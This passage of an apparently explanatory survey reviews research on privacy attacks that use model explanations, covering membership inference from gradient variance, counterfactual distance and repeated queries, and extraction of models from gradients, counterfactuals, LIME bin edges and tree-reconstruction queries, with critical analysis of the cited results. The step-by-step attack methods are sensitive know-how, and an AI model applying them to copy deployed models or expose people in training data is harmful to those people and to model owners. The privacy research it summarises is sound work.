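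To choose τ, the attacker can train *shadow models*, which imitate the target, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can find the threshold that best separates members from non-members for the shadow models and use it on the target. With three shadow models, the attack did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold. Choosing τ this way requires no queries to the target, and the attack itself requires one per record.

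Shokri and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets. Half of the records in each test were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack using gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Succeeds |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Succeeds |
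| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The models for Adult and Hospital barely *overfit*, meaning they did about as well on new records as on their training records, so the attacker had little to detect. The image models overfit badly, but gradient variance differs so much between images that a single threshold could not separate training images from others.

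Shokri and colleagues also combined the explanation with the prediction and the loss. The combination did no better than the best of the three alone, and they found no evidence that an explanation helps an attacker who already has the loss. Explanations therefore add the most risk of this kind when a system otherwise returns only a label.

Attacks on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many randomly altered copies of the input, did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect the attacks failed because both methods query the model on artificial inputs unlike the training data. But the evidence that LIME is harder to attack than the gradient is weak. LIME is slow, so they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records, and at that scale the gradient attack failed on Purchase too. Texas was the only dataset where the gradient attack worked and the LIME attack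 did not.

### A user who searches for the threshold

Shadow models require similar data and some knowledge of the target's design, and a user may have neither. In their 2024 follow-up, Kumari and colleagues ask whether such a user could find the threshold by querying the system repeatedly. They use the same signalling game as before, but EX now stands for the variance of the explanation.

They used five of the datasets in the table above, leaving out Hospital, and four attribution methods: Gradient*Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that counts only evidence for the prediction. As in the 2022 simulation, they generated the later explanations by geometric Brownian motion, this time with 100 values based on the variances for the test records. After calculating the two players' cutoffs, they counted how many of the model's training records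 had a variance below u_th, the system's blocking threshold.

With Gradient*Input, the attack identified more than 50% of the members in every dataset except CIFAR-10. With the other three explanation methods, it identified 100% of the members in Texas and Purchase but less than 50% in CIFAR-10. Of those three, only LRP allowed it to identify more than 50% in Adult. The game had no equilibrium on CIFAR-10 with any of the four methods, and Kumari and colleagues attribute this to large fluctuations in the variance.

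These results do not show that asking repeatedly helps an attacker, because the user in the experiment never does so. The 100 stages are random numbers, and the user sends the model no queries after the initial set of explanations. Kumari and colleagues also assume that both players know their best thresholds when the game ends, although the game was supposed to show the user finding theirs.

Even then, the experiment uses the system's threshold, not the user's. In the 2022 paper, u_th depends on the cost of detection, the payoffs, the discount rate, and the drift and volatility of EX. The follow-up has the same payoffs and the same equation for the system's value. None of these quantities measures how members differ from non-members. If the cost of detection doubled, the threshold would double too, and more members would fall below it even though the user had learned nothing new about them.

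Further tests with artificial data show that the attack depends little on the game. With 100 classes and a larger model, Kumari and colleagues found no equilibrium for any number of features, so they calculated the threshold from the last simulated value instead and reported the attack's accuracy.

### Why false positives matter

The "accuracy" that Kumari and colleagues report is the *true positive rate*, the share of members that the attack correctly calls members. They tested only members, so they could not measure the *false positive rate*, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly calls members. The true positive rate means very little without the false positive rate. The table shows three ways of sorting 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

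| Rule | Members it calls members | Non-members it calls members | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone a member | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Flip a coin | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name only the clearest cases | 51 | 10 | 5.1% | 1% | 52% |

An attacker who calls every record a member gets a perfect true positive rate but learns nothing about who was in the training data. Setting the threshold above the variance of every record would do this. The 50% benchmark that Kumari and colleagues use has no special meaning either. Guessing scored 50% in the tests by Shokri and colleagues because half the records were non-members. When every record is a member, guessing can score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the attacker guesses "member".

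The results for Texas and Purchase may include some real leakage, since Shokri and colleagues found a signal in both datasets in a balanced test. The Adult results are more informative, because Shokri and colleagues could not beat guessing with the gradient, yet Kumari and colleagues report more than 50% with the nearly equivalent Gradient*Input. A generous threshold would account for both findings.

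The lack of data on false positives also undermines a conclusion about overfitting. When Kumari and colleagues trained their models for longer, the true positive rate rose on Adult, stayed the same on Texas and fell on Purchase. They infer that overfitting does not necessarily help the attacker. But they recalculate the threshold from each model's explanations, so the true positive rate could change simply because the threshold moved.

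Overall accuracy can also make an attack look less harmful than it is. The third rule in the table is only 52% accurate, but 51 of the 61 people it labels as members really are members, and for them the privacy breach is serious. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, and at 0.1% or lower where there are enough records to measure it.

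The proportion of members among the people tested matters too. If an attacker used the same rule to look for 1,000 members among 100,000 people, it would flag the same 51 members along with 990 non-members, so about 95% of the people flagged would be non-members. An attacker with no other evidence of who is a member needs a false positive rate far below 1%.

### Distance to a counterfactual

The third rule in the table has the error rates of a real attack. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) used counterfactual explanations to look for members of the training data. If training pushes the decision boundary away from members, a rejected applicant who was in the training data should need a larger change to be approved. The attacker measures the distance c(x, x′) from the applicant's record x to the recommended point x′ and calls the applicant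 a member if the distance is large. This takes one query per person and doesn't require the correct answer or the loss. It works only on people the model rejects, since nobody else receives recourse.

They also tested a stronger version, a *likelihood-ratio test*. The attacker trains shadow models without the record in question, generates a counterfactual for the record from each, and notes the range of distances between the record and these counterfactuals. If the distance for the real model would be unusual for a model trained without the record, that is evidence that the record was in the training data.

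From each of three datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave 5,000 records to the model's owner and another 5,000 to the attacker. The datasets were Adult, the diabetes data, and HELOC, which contains applications for home equity credit. They generated counterfactuals with the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, with random search, and with CCHVAE, which uses a generative model to keep its recommendations realistic. The table gives the results of the likelihood-ratio test. AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positives, is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

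| Dataset | Counterfactual method | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | CCHVAE | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| HELOC | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| HELOC | Gradient | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| Adult | All three | 0.499 to 0.510 | 0.95% to 1.58% |
| Diabetes | Gradient and random search | 0.505 | 1.13% to 1.59% |

An attacker guessing at random would identify 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so the Adult and Diabetes results are close to chance. With random search on HELOC, the AUC is also close to chance, but the attack finds almost four times as many members as guessing would at that false positive rate, so a small group of people is exposed despite the average result.

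The best result does not support the theory behind the attack. For CCHVAE, Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the rule and call an applicant a member when the distance was unusually small. They attribute this to generative models' tendency to produce points close to their training data, which gives members nearby recommendations. If so, the leak comes from the tool that generates the recommendations rather than from the lender's decision boundary. The simpler distance rule, applied to CCHVAE in its original direction, found only 0.16% of members at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would find about 1%.

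On artificial data with many features, the likelihood-ratio test also beat attacks that used the loss and the correct answers. This is the main evidence against Shokri and colleagues' finding that explanations give an attacker nothing beyond the loss. But the advantage depended on having many features, and the three real datasets each had fewer than 50.

Oksuz and colleagues describe a larger gain in Ezzeddine and colleagues' study of brain recordings. Adding counterfactuals to a membership attack raised both its accuracy and its true positive rate from 58% to 77%. If half the tested records were members, the improved attack still wrongly identified 23% of non-members as members, too many for an attacker to be confident that any one person was in the training data.

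### Attacks that ask many times

Some attacks do gain from repeated queries. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More*, use an explanation to choose what to ask next. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack ranks an image's pixels by importance, alters the most or least important regions step by step, and records how the model's confidence falls. Predictions for members and non-members differ in how well they withstand these changes, so a second model can learn to tell the two groups apart. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats this attack as the state of the art.

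In a representative test on CIFAR-100, the AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 across seven explanation methods. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of members, 22 to 37 times as many as guessing would. In the search for 1,000 members among 100,000 people, an attack at the upper end of that range would flag 37 members and 99 non-members. Most of the people flagged would be non-members, but a flagged person would still be far more likely than average to be a member.

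Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without explanations. They divided each image into segments and altered those instead. This version also did much better than older attacks. Much of the gain therefore comes from getting predictions for many altered versions of the same record, so turning off explanations would not stop the attack.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a stronger version of the attack, which also uses an estimate of how the loss on each record changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it identified 15.7% to 16.5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, whichever of the seven explanation methods it used. This narrow range also suggests that the explanations did not supply most of the information, since results from such different methods should otherwise have varied more.

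The same comparison includes an attack, based on the work of Shokri and colleagues, that needs only one explanation per record. It could roughly separate members from non-members, with an AUC of around 0.8 on CIFAR-100. But it could rarely identify members with confidence, finding at most 0.6% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Repeated queries reveal the most when explanations contain actual training records. Some systems explain a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. Shokri and colleagues studied this kind of explanation on simple models. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so a user who submits a person's record may get the same record back, which proves that the person was in the training data.

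The user can also try to recover records they don't already have. Random queries soon stop revealing new ones, because a few unusual records, often mislabelled, influence predictions almost everywhere and keep reappearing. Shokri and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds where the records already recovered would not be influential and sends its next queries there. With high-dimensional data, it recovered almost the entire training set. Each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, the behaviour Kumari and colleagues set out to model.

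### Which records and explanations leak most

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that outliers and other difficult records repeatedly turn out to be the most exposed. This is compatible with the variance rule, even though the rule looks for records far from the boundary, where the easy cases are. Low variance is weak evidence that a typical applicant was in the training data, because a model trained without that applicant's record would probably give the same result. A model would normally be uncertain about a very unusual applicant, so low variance suggests that it was trained on that particular record.

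Attacks that set a separate standard for each record can exploit this. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) replaces the single variance threshold with a likelihood-ratio test, like the one for counterfactual distance. An attack by Ma and colleagues, which Oksuz and colleagues review, also selects vulnerable records in advance. It uses up to 500 queries and works even if the target returns only labels, because the attacker derives the explanations independently. Its precision is high because it leaves most people out, so its success rate is a poor guide to the average person's risk. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations by example expose minorities in particular, since unusual records have more influence on training.

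Ben Hmida and colleagues tested fifteen types of explanation on three sets of images, including GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Their attack used only the explanations, without labels or confidence scores. The table covers nine of the fifteen types and shows the share of members the attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Anchors are sets of features that are enough to keep a prediction stable, ProtoDash selects representative examples, and Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures the effect.

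| Explanation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| ProtoDash | 14.9% | 14.9% | 53.0% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 10.9% | 45.3% | 6.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Gradient (absolute values) | 5.2% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 16.4% | 43.5% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

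If these figures are right, LIME and SmoothGrad are much less safe than the earlier experiments suggested. But several choices in the experiment favour the attacker. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and picked the best. They trained their shadow model on 10,000 records that were also in the target's training set, so the attacker already had a fifth of the CIFAR training records. When they removed this overlap on CIFAR-10, the rate for LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6% and the rate for SmoothGrad fell from 10.4% to 5.7%. The rates for SHAP and Integrated Gradients rose slightly.

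The attack also depends on an unusual choice of non-members. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained and tested the shadow model on the same kind of data, the attack on SmoothGrad identified only 0.07% of members on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing. It became powerful after they took the shadow model's non-members from a different kind of data. They suggest that this better matches realistic conditions, but they don't establish why it helps so much. The GTSRB column is the least reliable because that test had only 1,500 non-members. At that size, a false positive rate of 0.1% is one or two images, so changing a few images could change the results considerably.

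The studies also disagree about overfitting. Shokri and colleagues and Pawelczyk and colleagues found that their attacks worked better on overfitted models, so a model that generalised well would protect its members. Ben Hmida and colleagues raised their CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%. They report that the attack weakened by only 0.2% on average, and conclude that leakage comes mainly from the explanation method. However, the average fall in their own figures is about two percentage points. About four fifths of that fall comes from Grad-CAM++, a method that highlights regions of an image. Its rate dropped from 18.0% to 6.1%, while the rates for the other six methods changed by about a point or less.

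## Copying a model from its explanations

Model extraction exposes the rule that a model learned from its training records, whereas membership inference exposes the people whose records were used. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) distinguishes two reasons for copying a model. Someone who wants to sell a rival service, or stop paying for the original, needs a copy that predicts real outcomes accurately. Someone who wants to study the original before attacking it needs a copy with high *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree.

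An applicant who wants to game the lender needs a copy with high fidelity, even where the lender's model is wrong. If the model wrongly approves people with some odd combination of ratings, the applicant hopes to find that mistake, which a faithful copy would repeat and an accurate copy would correct. The choice of inputs for measuring fidelity also matters, because a copy can agree with the original on 99% of typical applicants and still disagree on the unusual records that a gaming applicant would try.

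### A linear rule from a single answer

The lender approves applicants if 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 ≥ 5. Suppose it returns a probability of repayment, p, together with the gradient of p. At (4, 5) the score is 0.6 below the threshold, which the logistic curve turns into p = 35.4%. The gradient is

p(1 − p) × (0.6, 0.4) = 0.229 × (0.6, 0.4) ≈ (0.137, 0.092)

The applicant knows p, so they can divide the gradient by 0.229 to recover the weights. They can also calculate the threshold. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) is −0.6, their score of 4.4 is 0.6 below the threshold, so the threshold is 5 and one answer has revealed the whole rule. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, make the same calculation for a one-layer classifier of images with 784 pixels. Without gradients, an attacker would need 784 queries to identify that model.

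This requires both the probability and the gradient. Without p, the applicant would learn only the ratio of the two weights.

A counterfactual reveals as much without any probability. Under straight-line distance, the lender's advice to move from (4, 5) to (4.69, 5.46) is a step of (0.69, 0.46), perpendicular to the boundary and therefore a multiple of the weights. The boundary also passes through (4.69, 5.46), which gives

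0.69·x1 + 0.46·x2 = 0.69 × 4.69 + 0.46 × 5.46 ≈ 5.75

Dividing everything by 1.15 gives the lender's own formula, but the applicant can skip this step because any multiple of the formula leads to the same decisions.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one nearest counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features if the distance measure is smooth. The sum of absolute changes is not smooth, and under that distance the lender advises the applicant at (4, 5) to move to (5, 5). The applicant learns that debt counts at least as much as income, but many lines through (5, 5) would have produced the same advice.

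A second query helps only if the applicant chooses it well. Someone who asks about (3, 5) gets (5, 5) again and learns nothing new. To avoid this, Otto and colleagues use the first answer to find the direction in which the system moves people. They then query p points that together cover every direction, where p is now the number of features, and solve p linear equations for the boundary.

| The system returns | Queries needed, smooth distance | Queries needed, sum of absolute changes |
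|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 1 | p + 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual with a safety margin | 1, plus 1 for the decision | p + 1, plus p + 1 for the decisions |

These are upper limits, and they assume that the first query does not fall on the boundary. In the lender's case, two good queries are enough, although the formula allows three. The second row concerns *robust* counterfactuals, which go a little beyond the boundary so that the applicant still gets the loan after a small slip. Otto and colleagues conclude that robustness doubles the number of queries and so adds some protection, but they count a request for a decision separately from a request for a counterfactual. If a lender sends the rejection and the counterfactual in the same letter, the doubling disappears. The attacker must also know how far beyond the boundary the counterfactuals go.

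All of these results require the exact nearest counterfactual and features that can take any value. Yes-or-no questions on an application form don't meet the second condition. Linear models are still worth studying because, as Otto and colleagues note, banking rules that require explainable decisions push banks towards them.

### Gradients and neural networks

Milli and colleagues were the first to show that explanations could give away more complicated models. Their main theorem concerns a neural network with one layer of h hidden units:

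f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Each hidden unit i computes a weighted sum of the inputs, Aᵢ·x, and passes it on only if it is positive. At any given input, then, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, f is linear, and its gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. The attack looks for the places where units switch:

1. The attacker draws a random line through the input space and asks for the gradient at several points along it.
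2. If two points have different gradients, at least one unit switches between them. The attacker keeps halving the interval until it contains a single switch.
3. The attacker subtracts the gradient on one side of the switch from the gradient on the other. If the gradient changes from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.4), the unit that switched contributes (0.3, 0), give or take a minus sign.
4. After finding all h units, the attacker solves a set of linear equations, using the values of f at chosen points, to settle the signs.

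With high probability, this recovers a network that computes exactly the same function. The number of queries it takes is proportional to h log h and does not depend on d, the number of inputs. An attacker who received only the value of f would need at least on the order of d × h queries, because the network has about that many parameters and each answer supplies one number.

The theorem requires the weight vectors of the hidden units to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. A lender's model with two features could have at most two hidden units, and many practical networks far exceed this limit. To study such networks, Milli and colleagues trained some copies of image classifiers to match only the original's predictions and others to match both its predictions and its gradients.

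| Model | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | About a tenth as many | |

The MNIST convolutional copies reached 95% accuracy with these numbers of queries, and the target for the two larger networks was 75%. The comparison is a fair test of what gradients add because the rest of the attack stayed the same. However, Milli and colleagues measured accuracy on the true labels, so the results are weaker evidence of fidelity to the original model. Gradients also reduce the number of requests more than the amount of information the attacker receives, because a gradient is much longer than a prediction. On MNIST, a gradient has at least 784 numbers,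 one per pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840.

The advantage of using gradients shrank as the models became more complicated. It also depended on the copy's architecture. Gradients helped when a VGG11 network imitated ResNet-18, but hardly at all when ResNet-18 imitated VGG11. On MNIST, an attacker could make a fairly accurate copy even without real images. Gradients from ten queries on random noise produced a copy of the convolutional network with 84% accuracy, whereas predictions from 10,000 such queries produced one with 71%.

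Averaging the gradients with SmoothGrad gave practically no protection, but other evidence is less clear. Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues that generates its own images and uses the gradients to improve them. On CIFAR-10, it needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy, while a similar attack without explanations needed 20 million. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did not help the attack as much on CIFAR-10 as on simpler images. An attack that uses the gradient to choose its next query may need a more exact gradient than an attack that only tries to match it.

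### Counterfactuals as training data

A lender is unlikely to send applicants a raw gradient but might well include a counterfactual in a rejection letter. Aïvodji and colleagues were the first to use counterfactuals for extraction, with a method that works on any type of model. The attacker requests a prediction and a counterfactual for each input in a list, then trains a copy of the model on both. Each query yields one example on each side of the decision boundary, even if the lender rejects nearly everyone.

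They attacked small neural networks trained on the Adult census records, on COMPAS, which is used to predict reoffending, and on Default Credit, which has records of Taiwanese credit card users. The table shows the fidelity of the copies on Adult when the attacker did not know the network's design.

| What the attacker knows about the training data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
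|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has similar records | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Knows how often each value of each feature occurs | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Knows nothing and invents people at random | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Knowing the network's design made little difference. Fidelity improved further when the system returned several varied counterfactuals for each query, a feature meant to give applicants a choice.

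For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on decisions alone, using 8,059 queries about realistic people. Its fidelity was 81.3%, below every figure in the table. This is weak evidence of a large advantage for counterfactuals. The decision-only copy was 76.1% accurate on Adult, where about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, and the equivalent copy was 77.9% accurate on Default Credit, where about 78% of cardholders did not default. A model that gave everyone the more common answer would score the same, so these copies may have learned nothing else. Even with 1,000 counterfactuals, an attacker who knows nothing about the data gains about three points over a constant answer on Adult. The copies in the first two rows clearly learned a good deal, but better training on decisions alone might have closed some of the gap.

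Training on counterfactuals also introduces an error. The lender rejects (4, 5), which scores 4.4, and recommends (4.69, 5.46), which scores 5. A learning algorithm trained on one rejected point and one approved point tends to put the boundary midway between them, at a score of 4.7, although the true boundary runs through the recommended point. The copy then approves people the lender would reject. *DualCF* (2022) reduces this error by also requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. This second point is just on the rejected side, so the two counterfactuals are close together with the boundary between them. The attack needed far fewer queries to reach high fidelity.

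This requires the system to explain approvals as well as rejections. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) considers the more realistic case of an institution that gives explanations only to the people it rejects. If each explanation is the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, it reveals a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces there. With enough of these, an attacker can still closely approximate any boundary that bulges in only one direction.

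### Recovering a decision tree exactly

A copy trained on examples may agree with the original on every tested input and still differ on other inputs. For some models, the attacker can rule this out. Decision trees and random forests sort inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, so their boundaries always run parallel to the axes. The Tree Reconstruction Attack, introduced in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), uses this property to copy both kinds of model exactly.

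The attack needs a system that gives unusually informative answers. The attacker specifies a box, which is a range for every feature, and a point inside it. The system returns the nearest point in the box with a different prediction, or reports that there is none. Suppose the lender uses a decision tree that approves anyone with a debt rating above 6 and an income rating above 4, on scales from 0 to 10. The attacker always asks about the centre of a box.

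| Query | Box | Centre | Prediction | Nearest counterfactual in the box | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All applicants | (5, 5) | Rejected | (6, 5) | Splits the box at debt 6 |
| 2 | Debt up to 6 | (3, 5) | Rejected | None | Marks the whole box "reject" |
| 3 | Debt above 6 | (8, 5) | Approved | (8, 4) | Splits the box at income 4 |
| 4 | Debt above 6, income up to 4 | (8, 2) | Rejected | None | Marks the whole box "reject" |
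| 5 | Debt above 6, income above 4 | (8, 7) | Approved | None | Marks the whole box "approve" |

When no boxes remain, the copy matches the original everywhere. The attacker can also stop early and use the partial copy, which has provisional labels for the unfinished boxes.

Khouna and colleagues judge the attack by *competitive analysis*, a method for problems in which someone must act before knowing the whole situation, such as mapping a house with a robot. They compare the number of queries the attacker uses with the number that someone who already knew the tree would need to confirm it. Confirming a tree with n thresholds takes at least 2n + 1 queries. The lender's tree has two thresholds, so five queries is the best possible.

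The order in which the attacker finds the thresholds can make the attack less efficient. Suppose the lender approves everyone with an income rating above 7. It sends the rest to a manual review if their debt rating is above 6, and rejects them otherwise. From (5, 5), the nearest different outcome is at (6, 5), so the attacker splits on debt first. Both halves still contain the income threshold, and the attacker has to find it twice. The total is seven queries, while someone who knew to split on income first would need five. In general, for n thresholds spread over m features, the ratio is at most

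[2(1 + n/m)^m − 1] / (2n + 1)

For two thresholds on two features, the limit is 7/5 times the minimum. No other algorithm that repeatedly divides the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio, whichever point in each box it queries. But the guarantee becomes very weak as features are added. With 20 thresholds spread evenly over ten features, the limit is about 2,900 times the minimum.

In the experiments, the attack needed far fewer queries than in its worst case. It made exact copies of random forests trained on COMPAS with an average of 74 to 148 queries. The forests with 50 trees, which had over 9,000 nodes on average, took 148 queries. Khouna and colleagues also gave 3,000 queries on the same forests to attacks that train a copy. Those copies reached 98% to 100% fidelity, but with no certainty that they were exact.

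The COMPAS model has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so the trees in a large forest repeatedly divide the same small space. Khouna and colleagues note that such a forest often reduces to one compact tree. They did not report exact copies of forests with many features. On single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than *PathFinding*, an older exact method that requires the system to reveal which leaf of the tree an input reaches. The difference was smaller for large trees trained on the two datasets with over 40 features.

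More exact explanations do not always leak more, because exactness helps only an attacker whose method uses it. In one of their side results, the attacks that train a copy usually did better with rough counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used tool, than with the true nearest ones. The rough ones were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary.

### How much of the leak comes from the explanation

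Oksuz and colleagues express their comparison of the same attacker with and without explanations as a formula for the *marginal leak*:

marginal leak = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

In attack A, the attacker has background knowledge K, may send Q queries, and receives predictions o and explanations e. M measures the attack's success, for example by fidelity. The digit experiment by Milli and colleagues comes close to varying only the explanations. The comparison by Aïvodji and colleagues does not, because the number of queries changed as well.

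The definition doesn't specify what the attacker without explanations does instead, and this can change the answer completely. A good example is AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues that uses LIME or SHAP to decide what to query next. The attacker starts with a few realistic inputs of each class and requests an explanation for each. They pick the three features that the explanation ranks highest, change these one at a time to create new inputs, and query those. When the queries run out, they train a copy on all the answers. Oksuz and colleagues report high fidelity with 100 queries for a logistic regression model that diagnoses breast cancer. The attack needed broader data for complicated trees, and it failed on images, where a ranking of single pixels is not informative enough.

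Besides a ranking, LIME gives this attacker ranges of feature values. For tables of data, its standard version sorts each continuous feature into four bins, with edges at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of some background data. The lender's explanation might read "debt rating between 3.5 and 5: −0.2". AUTOLYCUS places its next queries just outside those edges, at 3.5 and 5, instead of taking a fixed step from the applicant's own rating.

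In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which of these parts of the attack helped. They used six datasets and five model families (logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests), for 30 combinations, and repeated each test on ten different splits of the data.

The first test replaced the ranking with a random choice of features, which should have lowered fidelity if the rankings were useful. On average, SHAP's ranking lowered fidelity by 0.16 percentage points compared with a random choice, and LIME's lowered it by 0.64. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Individual results varied widely. SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees that classify mushrooms and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression on the same data. The results showed no pattern that an attacker could use to predict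 when the ranking would help.

The bin edges did raise fidelity, by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points for a logistic regression model that chooses crops from soil and weather data. But the edges are percentiles of the background data, so they don't depend on the model. If the lender raised its threshold from 5 to 6 and kept the same past applicants, the edges would not change. An attacker with similar data can therefore calculate them.

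Magara and colleagues compared edges from the attacker's own data with the system's edges on the 12 combinations where the edges had reliably helped. The attacker's edges worked as well as the system's, with an average difference of 0.7 points in the attacker's favour. On the crop data, edges calculated from just one input per class added 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the system's edges. When the attacker's data covered only some of the classes (6 of 17 crops or 4 of 10 handwritten digits), the system's edges were better in all eight tests, by 5.4 points on average.

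They then built their own attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. It calculates its own bin edges, creates varied inputs by mixing and altering the ones it has, and looks for the boundary by repeatedly halving the path between two inputs with different predictions. The table compares average fidelity for five versions of the attack. The last three columns each show a single combination of data and model.

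| Attack | Uses from the system's explanations | All 30 combinations | Crops, logistic regression | Digits, random forest | Nursery applications, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | Nothing | 68.8% | 38.9% | 47.6% | 69.0% |
| AUTOLYCUS without bin edges | Ranking | 69.6% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and bin edges | 76.3% | 80.4% | 51.2% | 81.5% |
| Basic search with the attacker's own bin edges | Nothing | 76.8% | 82.3% | 56.7% | 76.5% |
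| CUTPURSE | Nothing | 80.1% | 91.6% | 73.4% | 71.0% |

The explanations in AUTOLYCUS appear to leak 7.5 points of fidelity when compared with the basic search, but nothing measurable when compared with an attacker who calculates their own bin edges. The second comparison is the right one for a lender deciding what to publish, since an attacker would not ignore data they already had. CUTPURSE's further gains come from a better search, so they don't measure the leak, but they do show that hiding the bin edges is a poor defence. On the four datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 7 points when the system revealed its edges and by 16 points when it did not. On the two datasets with only categories, such as the nursery applications, CUTPURSE did slightly worse than AUTOLYCUS, because percentiles of arbitrary category numbers are meaningless.

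Magara and colleagues limit their conclusion to the standard settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular data. Their attacker has some realistic inputs, receives probabilities as well as decisions, and knows which family of model to train. They did not test neural networks, and the only use of attributions they tested was choosing which features to change.

AUTOLYCUS keeps the order of the SHAP values but discards their sizes. An applicant who uses the sizes can recover both of the lender's weights after two queries, but one who uses only the order can learn only which feature mattered more. Attributions also seem to help more when the attack uses all of their numbers. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Yan and colleagues that trained copies of image classifiers to reproduce the original's attributions as well as its predictions. Compared with training on predictions alone, this raised the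 copies' accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST and 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

### What an attacker could work out without the explanation

The CUTPURSE result does not contradict the earlier ones, because gradients and counterfactuals depend on the model. If the lender changed its threshold, the applicant at (4, 5) would receive a different counterfactual. An attacker could not learn it from any amount of data about past applicants and would have to query the system. How much more an explanation leaks than a prediction then depends on how many ordinary predictions it takes to get the same information.

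If the system returns numerical scores, an attacker can estimate a gradient from predictions alone. The attacker changes each input slightly in turn and notes how the score moves, which takes one more prediction than there are inputs. That is three predictions for the lender and 785 for an MNIST image. Milli and colleagues show that their exact attack on neural networks still works with gradients estimated this way, but it needs about d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs. Gradients therefore save an attacker the most queries when a model has many inputs. The datasets in the CUTPURSE experiments had between 7 and 30 features, so true gradients would have saved those attackers much less than they saved on images.

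A counterfactual spares the attacker from having to search for the boundary by repeated halving. Such a search usually doesn't find the boundary point nearest to the original input, so it doesn't reveal which way the boundary faces. For a linear model with p features, the attacker would need p of these searches to learn as much as they would from a single nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance.

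The Tree Reconstruction Attack relies on information that predictions alone can't provide. When the system reports that a box contains no counterfactual, the attacker knows that the prediction is the same everywhere in the box. If the features are continuous, an attacker could test a million points in the same box and still miss a small region where the prediction changes. Magara and colleagues point out that deployed services rarely offer this kind of search, so few attackers will be able to use the attack, even though it has the strongest guarantee in this literature.

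### Looking for attackers among the queries

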